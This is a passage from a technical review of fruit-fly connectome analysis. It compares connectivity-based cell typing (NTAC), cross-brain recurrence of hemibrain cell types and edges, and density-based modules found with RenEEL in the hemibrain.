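1. Give all the other neurons the same arbitrary label.
2. Describe every neuron by its synapse counts to and from each label.
3. Give each neuron that isn't a seed the label of the closest seed, using the weighted Jaccard distance.
4. Recalculate the descriptions from the new labels and repeat.

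The labels are poor at first, but each round improves the descriptions used in the next. Schwartzman and colleagues say around ten rounds are enough and that a whole fly brain takes about ten minutes on an ordinary computer. Schlegel and colleagues' large NBLAST comparisons took one to two days on a machine with 112 processors.

The unseeded version finds its own seeds. It is an approximate form of colour refinement, in which neurons of one type need only have similar counts. The program starts with all neurons in one group and uses the most typical neuron as the first seed. For each other neuron, it calculates how much better the groups would fit if that neuron became a seed and nearby neurons joined it. The neuron that gives the greatest improvement becomes a seed, and the program runs the seeded version to form new groups. It then replaces each seed with the neuron closest to the middle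 of its group. The program repeats these steps until it reaches the number of groups the user chose.

Schwartzman and colleagues judged the results by comparing NTAC's labels with published cell types. They also tested two methods that use only NBLAST scores. One labels each neuron from its most similar labelled neighbours, and the other, kernel k-means, clusters neurons without using labels.

| Test | NTAC accuracy | Accuracy using NBLAST |
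|---|---|---|
| Right optic lobe, some labels | Above 90% with under 1% of neurons labelled | Below 50% with 35% labelled |
| Visual system, some labels | Above 95% with 2% labelled | Lower |
| Central brain, some labels | 87% with 80% labelled | About the same as NTAC |
| Right optic lobe, no labels | 75% | Below 10% |
| Visual systems, no labels | About 70% | Tested only on the right optic lobe |
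| Whole brain, no labels | 52% in the text, but omitted from the results | Not reported |

The whole-brain figure of 52% is doubtful. It appears in the preprint's text, but according to the caption of the results summary, the unseeded program took prohibitively long on the central brain and the whole brain, and those results are omitted. Until a results table or figure supports the 52%, it is safer to treat performance without labels as unknown outside the visual system and any other region with published results.

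The 70% figure has better support, but Schwartzman and colleagues gave the program the number of types in the published catalogue, which nobody would know for an untyped brain. They also matched its groups to the published types in whichever way gave the highest score. Even with these advantages, kernel k-means did far worse on the right optic lobe. Its accuracy fell as it improved its own measure of fit, perhaps because it was grouping cells from the same part of the visual field.

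NTAC's high accuracy with few labels partly reflects how the optic lobe's types were defined. Matsliah and colleagues had defined them using the same kind of synapse counts and the same distance measure as NTAC, and Matsliah is an author of both papers. The test therefore shows that NTAC can reproduce a connectivity-based classification from very few examples, but it doesn't show that the classification is right. NTAC did even better on a male optic lobe, which Nern and colleagues had catalogued in *Connectome-Driven Neural Inventory of a Complete Visual System*. That result is more reassuring because a different group had assigned the types.

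The central brain is a harder test because most of its types have few neurons. Schwartzman and colleagues labelled at least one neuron of each type, which means labelling half of a type that has one neuron on each side. When they chose the labelled neurons at random, without this guarantee, accuracy in the central brain fell. NTAC scores above 90% on the whole brain when it has labels, but more than half of the brain's neurons are in the optic lobes, where the task is easier.

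NTAC may be most useful as an assistant to human annotators. In every region that Schwartzman and colleagues tested, the correct type was among its top five predictions more than 90% of the time. NTAC works less well when neurons' partners are missing from the data. When the team gave it only the columnar neurons of the optic lobe, several types could not be told apart by their connections, though they can be in larger datasets. Bates and colleagues likewise note that methods such as NTAC work poorly on partly reconstructed wiring, which is a serious limitation for BANC.

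### How much of a cell type is wiring?

Most cell types in the central brain depend on shape as well as connections, so calling them "connectivity-based" is only partly accurate. In the hemibrain, connections mainly subdivided groups of similar-looking neurons. In FlyWire, matching neurons by shape supplied the labels needed to compare their connections, and most of the new types came from a distance that added measures of shape and connections. Both teams also used descent, doing much of their clustering within lineages or parts of them.

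Schlegel and colleagues defend this mixture. In their experience, matching neurons by shape is more robust than clustering them by connections, but sometimes less precise. Repeated clustering by connections can pick up peculiarities of a single brain. Neurons with similar connections may also come from different lineages or release different transmitters, and the team would then assign them to different types.

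Comparing cell types with modules is complicated because an algorithm that maximizes modularity uses only the graph, while the people who defined cell types also knew what the neurons looked like, where they lay and which stem cells they probably came from. If cell types predict neural activity better than modules do, some of the advantage may come from this extra information rather than from grouping neurons by shared partners. A fairer comparison would set modules against cell types derived from wiring alone, such as those from unseeded NTAC.

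Some evidence favors connectivity over shape when the two conflict. Matsliah and colleagues matched nerve cord neurons between animals by connectivity and, separately, by shape, using NBLAST. An expert examined the shape and synaptic partners of 300 neurons on which the methods disagreed. The expert preferred the connectivity match in 62% of cases and the NBLAST match in 7%, found the two equally plausible in 26%, and found both poor in 6%. A second expert reviewed 2,899 neurons that the methods had assigned to different types, and preferred connectivity in about 75% of cases and NBLAST in about 22%.

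These results favour connectivity for difficult cases, but they provide little information about the many neurons on which the methods agree. They also underestimate how well a person can classify neurons by shape, because the comparison used only NBLAST's top match, whereas annotators usually look at the top three to five before choosing.

Bates and colleagues automated the annotators' usual order of work for BANC. Their program uses NBLAST to propose types for each neuron, then chooses among them by comparing the neuron's connections with the average connections of each FlyWire type. The seeded version of NTAC can now also combine a neuron's connections with other features that the user supplies, according to the software's PyPI page, *Neuronal Type Assignment from Connectivity*.

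## Do the cell types recur in other brains?

A hemibrain cell type describes neurons from one side of one fly's brain, so it may hold for the whole species or only for that animal. Schlegel and colleagues tested this by treating every hemibrain type as a prediction about the FlyWire brain. A type passed if they could find a distinct group of neurons with the same properties on both sides.

They also checked whether individual neurons had counterparts. For each of 237 sampled hemibrain neurons, they judged whether any of the five FlyWire neurons with the best NBLAST scores was a plausible match. Extrapolating from this sample, they expect 99% of hemibrain neurons to have a close look-alike in FlyWire. So when a type fails the test, its neurons are usually present in the second brain but don't sort into the same groups.

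### What happened to the hemibrain types

Schlegel and colleagues searched FlyWire for the 5,235 types that the hemibrain team had defined by shape. They found 2,920 (56%) without ambiguity. Another 664 (13%) matched only after Schlegel's team merged or split them. Merges were slightly more common, as one would expect, since the hemibrain team had split types when in doubt. The other 1,651 (32%) had no reliable match.

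The hemibrain's border explains some of these failures, since neurons that lie wholly inside the volume were much easier to match. But when the team clustered large groups of unmatched neurons from both brains by their connections, the clustering split most of the old types and grouped their neurons with neurons from other types. The team concluded that most of the unmatched types don't recur across individuals, but conceded that it is hard to prove that a type doesn't exist.

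The types that the hemibrain team had added by comparing connections were re-identified far less often. Schlegel and colleagues found only 14% of these 640 types, or about 90, in FlyWire. This figure may be too low. Because they found these types hard to reproduce, by default they matched neurons only by the broader, shape-based type. Some of the other 550 may have counterparts in FlyWire that nobody looked for.

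Even so, we have good reason to distrust fine distinctions based on the wiring of one hemisphere. Suppose two neurons look identical, but one receives 30 synapses from some partner and the other receives 10. An analyst with only one hemisphere can't tell whether the difference is a rule of fly development or an accident. Accidents can be large. On the right side of FlyWire, the descending neuron DNp42 receives 34 synapses from a PLP146 neuron, but it receives none on the left side or in the hemibrain. An analyst who had only the right side would reasonably take this input for a feature of the DNp42 type.

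Repeated clustering can spread such an accident. CBLAST describes each neuron by the types of its partners, so once an analyst splits type A into A1 and A2, every neuron connected to A gains a new feature. Two of those neurons may now look different because one connects mainly to A1 and the other mainly to A2, and the analyst may put them in separate types too. Each split then appears to support the other, although both result from the same accident.

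### A definition that requires a second brain

Schlegel and colleagues responded by redefining a cell type as a group of neurons that each resemble some group in a second brain more closely than they resemble any other neuron in their own brain. "Any other neuron" presumably means neurons outside the group, since two L1 cells in one eye may resemble each other as closely as either resembles an L1 cell in another fly. Under this definition, two neurons in one brain belong to separate types only if they differ from each other more than each differs from its counterparts in other brains.

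The team applies the definition by cutting a clustering tree into the smallest clusters that contain neurons from every hemisphere, in roughly equal numbers.

This rule split the hemibrain type AOTU063 into two types. Its 18 neurons meet both criteria as one group, but clustering them by their connections gives two smaller groups that also meet both, and smaller groups take precedence under the rule. If one of the smaller groups had contained four neurons from the hemibrain and only one from each side of FlyWire, it would have failed the second criterion, and all 18 neurons would have remained one type.

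The second criterion makes sense only because connectomes include every neuron in the mapped region. In a random sample of cells, a cluster could be unbalanced by chance.

The team also tried the method on a harder case, the fan-shaped body, which is part of the fly's navigation centre. They retyped two large groups of neurons there without using the hemibrain types. For the 357 columnar neurons, five of the seven new types matched one hemibrain type each, and the other two merged several. In the second group, of 897 neurons, those of the same type lie in almost exactly the same place, so the team could use shape as well as connections. They found 114 types where the hemibrain had 146. Of these new types, 44% correspond to a single hemibrain type, 11% come from splitting one and 12% from merging several. The remaining 33% recombine neurons from different hemibrain types, so merging or splitting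 alone could not have produced them. About two thirds of the types therefore have a simple relation to the hemibrain types, much as in the rest of the brain.

The criteria require types defined this way to recur in the three hemispheres used to define them, so a real test needs a hemisphere that played no part in the definition. Schlegel and colleagues ran a limited version of this test on the new types they had defined from the two sides of FlyWire alone. They added the hemibrain and repeated the clustering for 25 hemilineages that the hemibrain's border does not cut. Of the new types, 70% survived, some after a merge or a split. The figure rises to 84% when ignoring cases where only one neuron changed clusters.

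These were probably difficult neurons, since those with a clear hemibrain match already had a type. So 70% is probably a better result than it looks beside the hemibrain types' own success rate, which is only slightly lower.

### Which connections recur?

Schlegel and colleagues also compared the connections between types matched across hemispheres, counting an edge between two types if their neurons shared even one synapse. FlyWire contains 53% of the hemibrain's edges. The two sides of FlyWire agree only slightly better, with 61% of the edges on the left also found on the right and 59% of those on the right also found on the left. So most of the disagreement between the two flies also occurs between the two sides of one fly's brain.

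Weak edges account for most of the variation between hemispheres. If an edge has only one synapse in the hemibrain, the chance of finding it in both FlyWire hemispheres is 16%. An edge with more than ten synapses in any one hemisphere appears in the other two more than 90% of the time. Only 16% of edges are this strong, but they contain about 79% of all synapses. Measuring each edge as a share of the receiving type's total input corrects for differences in how completely each brain was reconstructed. Edges that supply at least 0.9% of the input recur more than 90% of the time, and those that supply about 2.6%, or 31 synapses, recur 99% of the time. These are averages, and the 34-synapse input to DNp42 is an exception. It would count as strong by this standard, but two of the three hemispheres lack it.

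The ten-synapse threshold applies to pairs of types, whereas Dorkenwald and colleagues required five synapses between pairs of neurons. If type A has many neurons, its 12 synapses onto type B could be single synapses between 12 different pairs of neurons. A filter on pairs of neurons would delete all of them, but grouping the neurons by type first preserves the connection, which is probably reliable.

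The weight of an edge is less reproducible than its existence. An edge with 30 synapses in the hemibrain has 29 on average in FlyWire, but a quarter of such edges have fewer than 13 and 5% have only one or two. Within FlyWire, a quarter of edges with 30 synapses on one side of the brain have 21 or fewer on the other.

Some of this variation comes from errors in the maps. To estimate how much, the team scaled up the synapse counts on FlyWire's left side to approximate a complete brain. They then randomly removed and added synapses at rates that matched the known gaps and detection errors, and repeated this 500 times. On average, 65% of the observed variation in weight between the two sides fell within the range that errors alone could produce. The team advises against interpreting differences of 30% or less.

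These results support the cell types as well as the edges. The team matched most types by shape, so agreement in their wiring is partly independent evidence that the matches are right. But the analysis includes only 2,954 hemibrain types. It excludes types without a match in FlyWire, Kenyon cells, and the neurons that carry visual signals into the central brain. Edges among the excluded neurons may be less reliable.

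### Kenyon cells recur as a population

The mushroom body has more Kenyon cells in FlyWire, with 2,580 on the left and 2,597 on the right, than in the hemibrain, with 1,917. Schlegel and colleagues describe this as 30% more per hemisphere, though their counts give about 35%. FlyWire has almost twice as many cells of one type, KCg-m, but the number of another type, KCab, is similar in both brains. Earlier work found that protein starvation in larvae can increase the number of KCg-m cells, so the two flies may have had different diets.

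Although FlyWire has almost twice as many KCg-m cells as the hemibrain, in both brains they make 32% of the Kenyon cells' output synapses and receive 45% of the Kenyon cells' input synapses. They also receive about 55% of the connections that olfactory projection neurons make onto Kenyon cells. Each KCg-m cell receives less input in FlyWire because it samples fewer odour channels. It has input from 5.7 to 5.9 types of projection neuron on average, compared with 8.8 in the hemibrain, and the average connection is about equally strong. Each cell also receives less inhibition from APL, a single large neuron that damps the activity of all the Kenyon cells, so the ratio of excitation to inhibition barely changes.

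The team used a simple model to ask why a larger population might need fewer inputs per cell. In the model, each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from K odour channels and subtracts a uniform amount of inhibition. The model then measures how many independent patterns the population's activity contains:

dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

Each variance belongs to one independent pattern of activity. The dimension is 1 if all the cells rise and fall together, and 50 if activity is spread evenly over 50 patterns. A higher dimension should make odours easier to tell apart. With FlyWire's cell numbers, the dimension peaks at a lower K than with the hemibrain's, which is consistent with the difference in K between the two brains.

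The model only weakly supports this explanation, because nobody has shown that the mushroom body maximizes dimension, and the team set the strength of inhibition with an arbitrary constant. Experiments that genetically increased the number of Kenyon cells also suggested the opposite response, a modest increase in inputs per cell. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the timing of the change, or the cell types it affected, may explain the conflict.

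The odour inputs of individual Kenyon cells are largely random, although at least one study has found some structure in them. Two KCg-m cells in the same brain may therefore share few inputs, and there is no reason to expect either to have an exact counterpart in another fly. The cell type is a better unit than the single cell for these neurons, because merging the cells of a type into one node keeps the stable part of the circuit and discards the random part. However, KCg-m could fail the multi-brain definition, which requires roughly equal numbers of cells in each brain, because one brain has almost twice as many KCg-m cells as the other. This is a weakness in the definition, since few people would doubt that KCg-m is the same type in both brains.

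Most types vary much less. About one in six matched types has a different number of cells on the two sides of FlyWire, and one in three differs between FlyWire and the hemibrain. The average difference between brains is only 0.8 cells. Of the types with a single neuron on each side of FlyWire, only 3% have more than one in the hemibrain.

### A male brain and three nerve cords

The male central nervous system added a third brain to the comparison. In their preprint, Berg and colleagues matched 96.4% of its central brain neurons and 98.8% of its optic lobe neurons to at least one of the two female brains. They changed the type of about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. They report that matching the hemibrain to FlyWire had required changes to more than 44% of types, and they interpret the drop as a sign that cell type definitions are converging.

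The drop from 44% to 4% overstates the improvement, because the first figure counts types and the second counts neurons. More than half of FlyWire's neurons are in the optic lobes, where types tend to have many cells. If all the revised neurons were among the 32,388 neurons intrinsic to the central brain, they would make up about 17% of that group. The definitions are probably converging, but more slowly than the two figures suggest.

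The match rates are also not a blind test, because Berg and colleagues typed the male's neurons mainly by comparing them with earlier datasets, so they were looking for types they already knew. A stricter test would be to type the male brain from scratch and only then compare the results with those datasets.

The optic lobes come closer to that, because Nern and colleagues had already typed the male's right lobe largely from scratch. Of 249 types that lie wholly within the optic lobe, Berg and colleagues identified only three as specific to one sex and one as differing between the sexes. When they typed the left lobe, they found convincing counterparts for all but three of the optic lobe types in the earlier catalogue, and they suspect those three are aberrant cells. A catalogue from one hemisphere therefore held up much better here than in the central brain. This is probably because many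 optic lobe types have hundreds of cells on each side, so an analyst can see how much cells of one type vary. An analyst can't do this within one hemisphere for a central brain type that has only one cell per side.

Types that exist in only one sex can't meet the first criterion of the multi-brain definition, since no female brain contains neurons of a male-specific type. Berg and colleagues instead required such a type to appear on both sides of the brain and to have no probable match in the other sex. With only one male brain, these requirements can't fully distinguish types typical of males from types peculiar to this one.

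Genetic evidence suggests that most male-specific types recur in other males. Two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, direct the sexual development of fly neurons. The team estimated which neurons express them by comparing the connectome with microscope images of other flies. They labelled 89% of the male-specific neurons in the central brain as expressing at least one of the genes, compared with 6.4% of neurons that are alike in both sexes. The difference should be much smaller if most male-specific types were peculiar to one fly.

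Wiring diagrams of the nerve cord now exist for two males and one female. Matsliah and colleagues aligned them without using the neurons' shapes. Their algorithm looks for the one-to-one pairing of neurons that makes the connection weights in two nerve cords overlap as much as possible. A one-to-one pairing can't be right for every neuron, because 34% of the 3,425 types shared by the two males have different numbers of cells in each. (This is close to the one in three that differ between FlyWire and the hemibrain.) The team therefore used the pairing to calculate how similar any two neurons' connections are, and gave each neuron in the female the type of the most similar neuron in a male.

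To find sex differences, they measured how closely each neuron resembled its twin on the other side of the same nerve cord and its best match in the animal of the other sex. A neuron that resembles its twin far more than anything in the other sex is a candidate for a sex-specific type. When they compared the two males in the same way, most neurons matched the other animal about as well as their own twin, so ordinary variation between individuals is less likely to explain the differences between the male and the female.

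| Comparison | Alike in both sexes | In both sexes but different | Male-specific | Female-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types in the brain (Berg and colleagues, preprint) | 7,205 | 114 | 262 | 69 |
| Types intrinsic to the nerve cord (Matsliah and colleagues) | 2,344 in the male, 2,362 in the female | 144 | 205 | 190 |

The two rows measure different things. Berg and colleagues looked for clear differences in shape, whereas Matsliah and colleagues looked for differences in connections and set their cut-offs to reproduce known sex differences. Sex-specific types make up a larger share of types in the nerve cord than in the brain, but the different methods could account for some of that gap.

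The 190 female-specific types are the least certain. They come from the two sides of one animal, BANC, whose wiring diagram is far from complete. Missing connections could make a female neuron look different from its male counterpart. Mapping a second female nerve cord would show how many of these types recur, as FlyWire did for the hemibrain types.

BANC adds less to the evidence about types in the brain, because Bates and colleagues mostly transferred existing labels to it. They found a label for 93.1% of neurons in the central brain and nerve cord, and they attribute the difficulty of labelling the rest to variation between flies and limits in the data. They also report that connection strengths between matched types agree closely with those in other connectomes, which is more informative than the number of labels.

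### Have modules passed a similar test?

The comparisons above all test cell types, not whether a partition into modules recurs in another brain. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* identifies its communities in one male nerve cord, and Bates and colleagues derive their behaviour-centric modules from BANC alone. These modules may be real features of the species, but so far each set is a prediction from one animal, roughly as the hemibrain types were in 2020.

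The data for a test now exist. Researchers could partition the two male nerve cords separately, match their neurons, and count how often two neurons that share a module in one animal also share one in the other. They would need to compare this count with chance, because partitions with a few very large modules will group many of the same pairs by luck. Comparing the left and right sides of one brain, which is possible with flow-based modules, is a weaker test for the same reason as with types.

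Coarse modules might well recur in other brains. Edges with more than ten synapses hold about 79% of the synapses between matched types and nearly always recur, so an algorithm that weights edges by synapse count would be working with much the same graph in each brain. The exact membership of the modules is less certain. Around half of all edges between types differ from one brain to the next, and McDiarmid and Skerman showed that adding or removing a single edge can change which nodes belong together in the best partition.

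Another advantage of cell types is that researchers have already revised them against a second and a third brain, keeping about two thirds of the original hemibrain types. This advantage doesn't depend on whether neurons are grouped by shared partners or dense links, because researchers could also search for modules in several brains at once and keep only those that appear in each.

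## What did density-based modules reveal in the hemibrain?

The most direct comparison of modules with cell types comes from Kunin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Modular Structure of the Drosophila Connectome*. They partitioned the hemibrain using only its connections, then looked up each neuron's published type. They did this at seven levels of detail, from eight large modules to 4,421 small ones. The large modules mostly follow brain regions and pathways that anatomists already knew, and they tend to contain whole cell types. The small ones often split types, and in at least two places the splits follow a repeated wiring pattern that a list of types would not show.

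### A score with an adjustable scale

Kunin and colleagues partitioned a graph of 21,733 neurons and 2,872,500 edges. They discarded the direction of the connections, so if neuron A sends 20 synapses to neuron B and B sends 5 back, the graph has one edge between them with a weight of 25. The modules therefore don't show which neurons are a given neuron's sources and which are its targets. The team considered direction later, when they examined individual modules.

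In a graph this large, plain modularity tends to merge small groups. The team therefore used generalised modularity density, a score that Guo, Singh and Bassler (2020), in *Resolution limit revisited*, designed to avoid the problem:

Q_g = sum over groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²] × ρ^χ

The part in brackets is plain modularity. The density, ρ, is L divided by the number of pairs of nodes in the group. In a connectome, this is the average number of synapses per pair of neurons. The exponent χ controls how much density matters. At χ = 0, ρ^χ equals 1, so the score is plain modularity. Higher values of χ favour smaller and more tightly connected groups.

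In the ring of 30 five-node sets, plain modularity is higher when neighbouring sets are merged into pairs (0.888) than when they are kept separate (0.876). But a single set has all 10 of its possible links, for a density of 1, while a merged pair has 21 of 45, for a density of 0.47. Weighting by density at χ = 1 therefore leaves the separate sets at 0.876 and lowers the merged pairs to about 0.41. Any χ above about 0.02 is enough to give the correct division into separate sets.

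Real groups usually have more than one link between them, which makes it less obvious whether to merge them. Guo and colleagues calculated the threshold above which the score merges two groups, measured as the share of possible links between them that exist. For two equal, fully connected groups in a very large network, the threshold is 0 at χ = 0, so any link is enough to merge them. It rises to 26% at χ = 0.5 and 41% at χ = 1.

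The mathematics doesn't determine which threshold is right. In a network of American college football games, Guo and colleagues found that plain modularity merged two conferences (leagues whose members mostly play one another). At χ = 3, the score separated them and also split three other conferences into their official divisions. Conferences and divisions are both real groups, so neither partition is wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing χ to match known groups, or using χ = 1 if there are none. Kunin and colleagues instead compared results at several values of χ.

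Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which partition scores highest, so the modules would be unaffected if a reconstruction missed the same share of synapses on every edge. Losses that vary from one region to another could still change the modules.

### Searching for the best partition

Finding the partition with the highest score is as hard as it is for plain modularity, so Kunin and colleagues used an approximate method called RenEEL. Guo, Singh and Bassler (2019), in *Reduced network extremal ensemble learning (RenEEL) scheme for community detection*, describe the steps:

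1. Run a fast, partly random algorithm many times to produce a collection of partitions. Kunin and colleagues typically started with 100.
2. Find the core groups, which are sets of nodes that every partition puts in the same module. Merge each core group into a single node and add up its links.
3. Partition this smaller network with the fast algorithm.
4. If the new partition scores higher than the worst one in the collection and isn't already there, replace the worst one with it. Otherwise, delete the worst one.
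5. Repeat from step 2 until only one partition remains.

This saves time because the search concentrates on the nodes that the partitions group differently. In a network of 1,133 email users, the partitions in the first collection shared 446 core groups, and after about 300 rounds only 10 remained. However, RenEEL never divides a core group after forming it, so a mistake shared by all the early partitions will also appear in the final one.

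Kunin and colleagues found the following modules in the hemibrain:

| χ | Modules | Average neurons per module | Average synapses per pair of neurons in a module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2,717 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 700 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 175 | 277 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 440 | 67 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 1,485 | 16 | 23.5 |
| 0.75 | 3,076 | 7.5 | 27.6 |
| 1 | 4,421 | 5.1 | 30.4 |

The averages leave out modules that consist of a single neuron. The totals imply that these make up more than half of the modules at χ = 0.05 and χ = 0.1, so the module counts at those settings are more than twice the number of groups with multiple neurons.

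To check that the result didn't depend on RenEEL's random choices, the team ran it 100 times. Pairs of neurons that shared a module in every run or in none were orders of magnitude more common than pairs that shared one in only some runs. This suggests that the search is consistent, but any partition with many modules will separate most pairs, so much of the agreement is to be expected.

The team also removed synapses that the detection software had marked as doubtful. The large modules changed little, but at higher values of χ the thinned network broke into more modules than the original, which suggests that missing synapses can split a real group. Kunin and colleagues therefore advise readers to trust the structure they found but not to treat a failure to find structure elsewhere as evidence that none exists.

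### A trial on a larva

Kunin and colleagues first tried the method on a larval mushroom body, a network of 365 neurons whose organisation researchers already understood well. At χ = 0 it gave five modules. Two were the left and right halves of the mushroom body, and a third contained 34 neurons with branches on both sides, many of them in left-right pairs. The fourth had only three neurons, strongly connected to one another. The fifth had five very young Kenyon cells with few connections to anything, including each other, so a module found by this method can be a group of leftover neurons rather than a densely connected set.

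At higher values of χ, each half split again into one part containing the neurons that carry signals into and out of the mushroom body's lobes and another containing the projection neurons that bring in sensory information. The method divided the Kenyon cells, which connect to both groups, according to where their connections were stronger. Kenyon cells are the clearest class of neuron in the mushroom body, so a method for finding types should keep them apart from the others. Spectral methods, which group neurons with similar partners, had mostly done this in the same network.

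### Eight modules for half a brain

Several of the eight large modules in the adult hemibrain match structures that anatomists had described long before. One matches the mushroom body, and another matches the fan-shaped body. Of the 2,391 neurons in the fan-shaped body module, 97% have synapses in that structure, and these make up 90% of all the hemibrain neurons that do. A third module matches the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped part of the navigation centre, together with the pathway that carries information about polarised light to it from the optic lobe.

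The smell pathway falls mainly in a module that joins the right antennal lobe to the right lateral horn. The DA1 lPN and its partners in the pathway probably belong to that module.

Two more modules share most of the lower brain and the parts of the optic lobe that the hemibrain includes. The smallest module has 88 neurons, all from the lobula plate, a visual region at the edge of the mapped volume. Many of them are incomplete, so this module may result as much from where the map ends as from how the brain is organised.

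The modules reflect more than physical proximity. Two of the visual pathways extend across nearly the whole width of the hemibrain, while the mushroom body and the regions around it lie close together but fall into different modules. Neurons from the same fibre bundle tend to fall into the same large module, so shared descent may explain some of the agreement between modules and anatomy. Kunin and colleagues thought that many known groups of related neurons each fell within a single module, but they could compare the groups and modules only by eye.

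As χ rises, most of the smaller modules fall within the larger ones. On average, a module found at a higher χ is at least 85% contained in one of the original eight. The team partitioned the whole network afresh at each value of χ, so the method doesn't guarantee this nesting, and it is some evidence that the brain's wiring is hierarchical. The nesting isn't perfect, though. Of the 4,345 neurons in the largest module at χ = 0.05, 87% come from one of the original modules and 11% from another.

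The fan-shaped body gives the best example of finer structure. Anatomists divide it into layers, and Scheffer and colleagues marked nine in the hemibrain. At χ = 0.1 its module split into four, which roughly correspond to layer 1, layer 2, layers 3 to 6 and layers 7 to 9. At χ = 0.5 the modules separated seven layers, counting layers 4 and 5 as one and layers 7 and 8 as one. The divisions may matter for function, since earlier experiments linked the lower layers to navigation and the upper ones to arousal.

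Kunin and colleagues describe this as automatic recovery of the layers, which is fair for the four-way split. At finer settings, though, several modules lie mainly within each layer, and someone without a map of the layers would need to know where the synapses were to identify the layers.

### Dividing the superior neuropils

Kunin and colleagues present their proposal about the superior neuropils as new. These regions near the top of the brain lack visible layers or compartments, and the large modules divide them in two. The medial and intermediate parts, from both sides of the brain, form one module, which the team interprets as a link between the fan-shaped body and the mushroom body. The right lateral part belongs to the smell module, along with the antennal lobe and lateral horn.

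A division like this is most valuable where anatomy gives little guidance, but it is also hardest to check there. Weber-Langstaff, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check in *The Oviposition Inhibitory Neuron is a Potential Hub of Multi-Circuit Integration*, a later study that Kunin co-authored. They studied oviIN, a large neuron that helps control egg-laying and receives most of its input in the superior neuropils. They took the 1,832 neurons that send it signals, kept only the connections among them, and ran RenEEL at χ = 0, which gave seven modules of 199 to 347 neurons.

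These modules bear little relation to those from the whole hemibrain. Neurons from the medial and intermediate module are spread across all seven. The team compared the two partitions by dividing the number of neuron pairs that share a module in both by the number that share one in either. This fraction was below 0.2 at every value of χ, only slightly higher than for shuffled labels. Agreement between repeated runs on the smaller network averaged 0.89, so randomness in the search can't explain most of the difference.

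FS1A neurons carry signals out of the fan-shaped body and are one of the strongest inputs to SMP386 neurons, which are in the superior neuropils. In the whole hemibrain, the two types fall into separate modules because each connects more densely with other neurons from its own region. Excluding most of those neurons makes the link between the two types more prominent, and they fall into the same module.

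A neuron's module therefore depends on which other neurons the analyst includes. The boundary in the superior neuropils may be a real feature of the whole network and still divide circuits important for egg-laying.

There is some evidence that the seven smaller modules are meaningful. Neurons in the same module receive input from the same cells elsewhere in the brain more often than expected by chance, and those inputs were not used in the clustering. One module also contains several types that earlier experiments had linked to aggression in females. But most of the types in these modules are uncharacterised, and Weber-Langstaff and colleagues say they have not identified circuits, so the division of the superior neuropils is best treated as a hypothesis about where to look for them.

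### How far do modules and types overlap?

Kunin and colleagues compared modules with types using two measures. Heterogeneity is the variety of types within a module, measured as Shannon entropy:

heterogeneity = −(sum over types of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the share of the module's neurons that belong to a given type. A module with only one type has a heterogeneity of 0 bits, and one with equal numbers of four types has 2 bits.

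Completeness measures how much of each type the module has captured:

completeness = sum over types of p × (share of the type's neurons that are in the module)

Suppose a module contains all 5 neurons of type X and 5 of the 20 neurons of type Y. Each type makes up half of the module, so the module's heterogeneity is 1 bit. The module contains all of X and a quarter of Y, so its completeness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

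Modules and cell types divide the neurons quite differently, even when there are similar numbers of each. If they were the same groups, every module would have a heterogeneity of 0 and a completeness of 1. This would have been nearly possible at χ = 1, where there are 4,421 modules, compared with the hemibrain's 5,620 types. But the average completeness there is only about 0.4, as it is at every other value of χ above 0 that the team tried.

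Size accounts for part of this low figure, because a module of five neurons can hold at most 5% of a type that has 100. But a type with only one neuron in the hemibrain is always complete, whichever module contains it, and this raises the average. Later work also revised many of the hemibrain types, which complicates the comparison. Low completeness alone is therefore not evidence that the modules are wrong.

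Larger modules agree with the types much better. At χ = 0, the eight modules have an average completeness of 0.8. At higher values of χ, excluding modules with fewer than ten neurons raises the average to between 0.5 and 0.7, and modules with at least 100 neurons average 0.8 to 0.9. A random set of 100 neurons would include only about 0.5% of a large type. Large modules also contain fewer types than they do when the type labels are shuffled. So dense connections and cell types are far from independent, and a large module is mostly a collection of whole types.

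In a few places, a small module can coincide with a type. Many of the ring neurons in the ellipsoid body connect to all the others of their own type, so they meet the definitions of both a type and a module. At χ = 1, their modules contain only one or two types. Kenyon cells are also densely connected to one another, but the connections are weak, and at higher values of χ the cells no longer stay in the same module.

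### Repeated circuits inside a type

A cell type that splits across more and more small modules as χ increases may be part of a repeated circuit if each module has a similar mix of neurons. To find candidates, Kunin and colleagues increased χ and tracked how much of each type stayed together in one module and how much of each module consisted of that type.

One candidate involves two types in the fan-shaped body. Each PFG neuron connects the protocerebral bridge, another part of the navigation centre, to one column of the fan-shaped body. Each hΔK neuron stays within the fan-shaped body and links two columns on opposite sides of the midline. At χ = 0.5, all 31 hΔK neurons and all 18 PFG neurons share a module with every member of four smaller types. That module has a completeness of 1 and a heterogeneity of about 1.9 bits.

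At χ = 1 it breaks into small modules arranged side by side across the fan-shaped body. Each has one or two PFG neurons and up to three hΔK neurons per PFG neuron. Much like in the example of parallel chains, neurons of different types connect strongly within these modules, while neurons of the same type have few, weak connections with one another. A cell-type graph would show a single edge between hΔK and PFG, but not which hΔK neurons connect to which PFG neurons.

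Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) had already described this circuit in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*. Working through the navigation centre type by type, they traced the connections between hΔK and ExR3, one of the four smaller types, as part of a route linking neurons that regulate sleep and waking. The modules added an automatic way to find the repeated columns and suggested that two other types, FB6D and FB6M, may also take part in the circuit.

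The second pattern is in the pathway for polarised light. Cells of a type called MC61 carry visual signals from the medulla to the anterior optic tubercle, a small region at the front of the brain. There they connect to TuBu neurons, which carry the signals towards the ellipsoid body. At χ = 0.75, the modules made up mainly of MC61 cells form a mosaic of tiles in the tubercle. In a typical tile, several MC61 cells all connect to the same one or two TuBu neurons. These modules include 258 of the 346 MC61 cells.

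The tiles divide cells of a single type by location, which suggests that each TuBu neuron receives signals from one part of the visual field. Kunin and colleagues couldn't confirm this because the hemibrain doesn't include the medulla, where the MC61 cells collect their input. Again, Hulse and colleagues had already described the arrangement, though in less detail.

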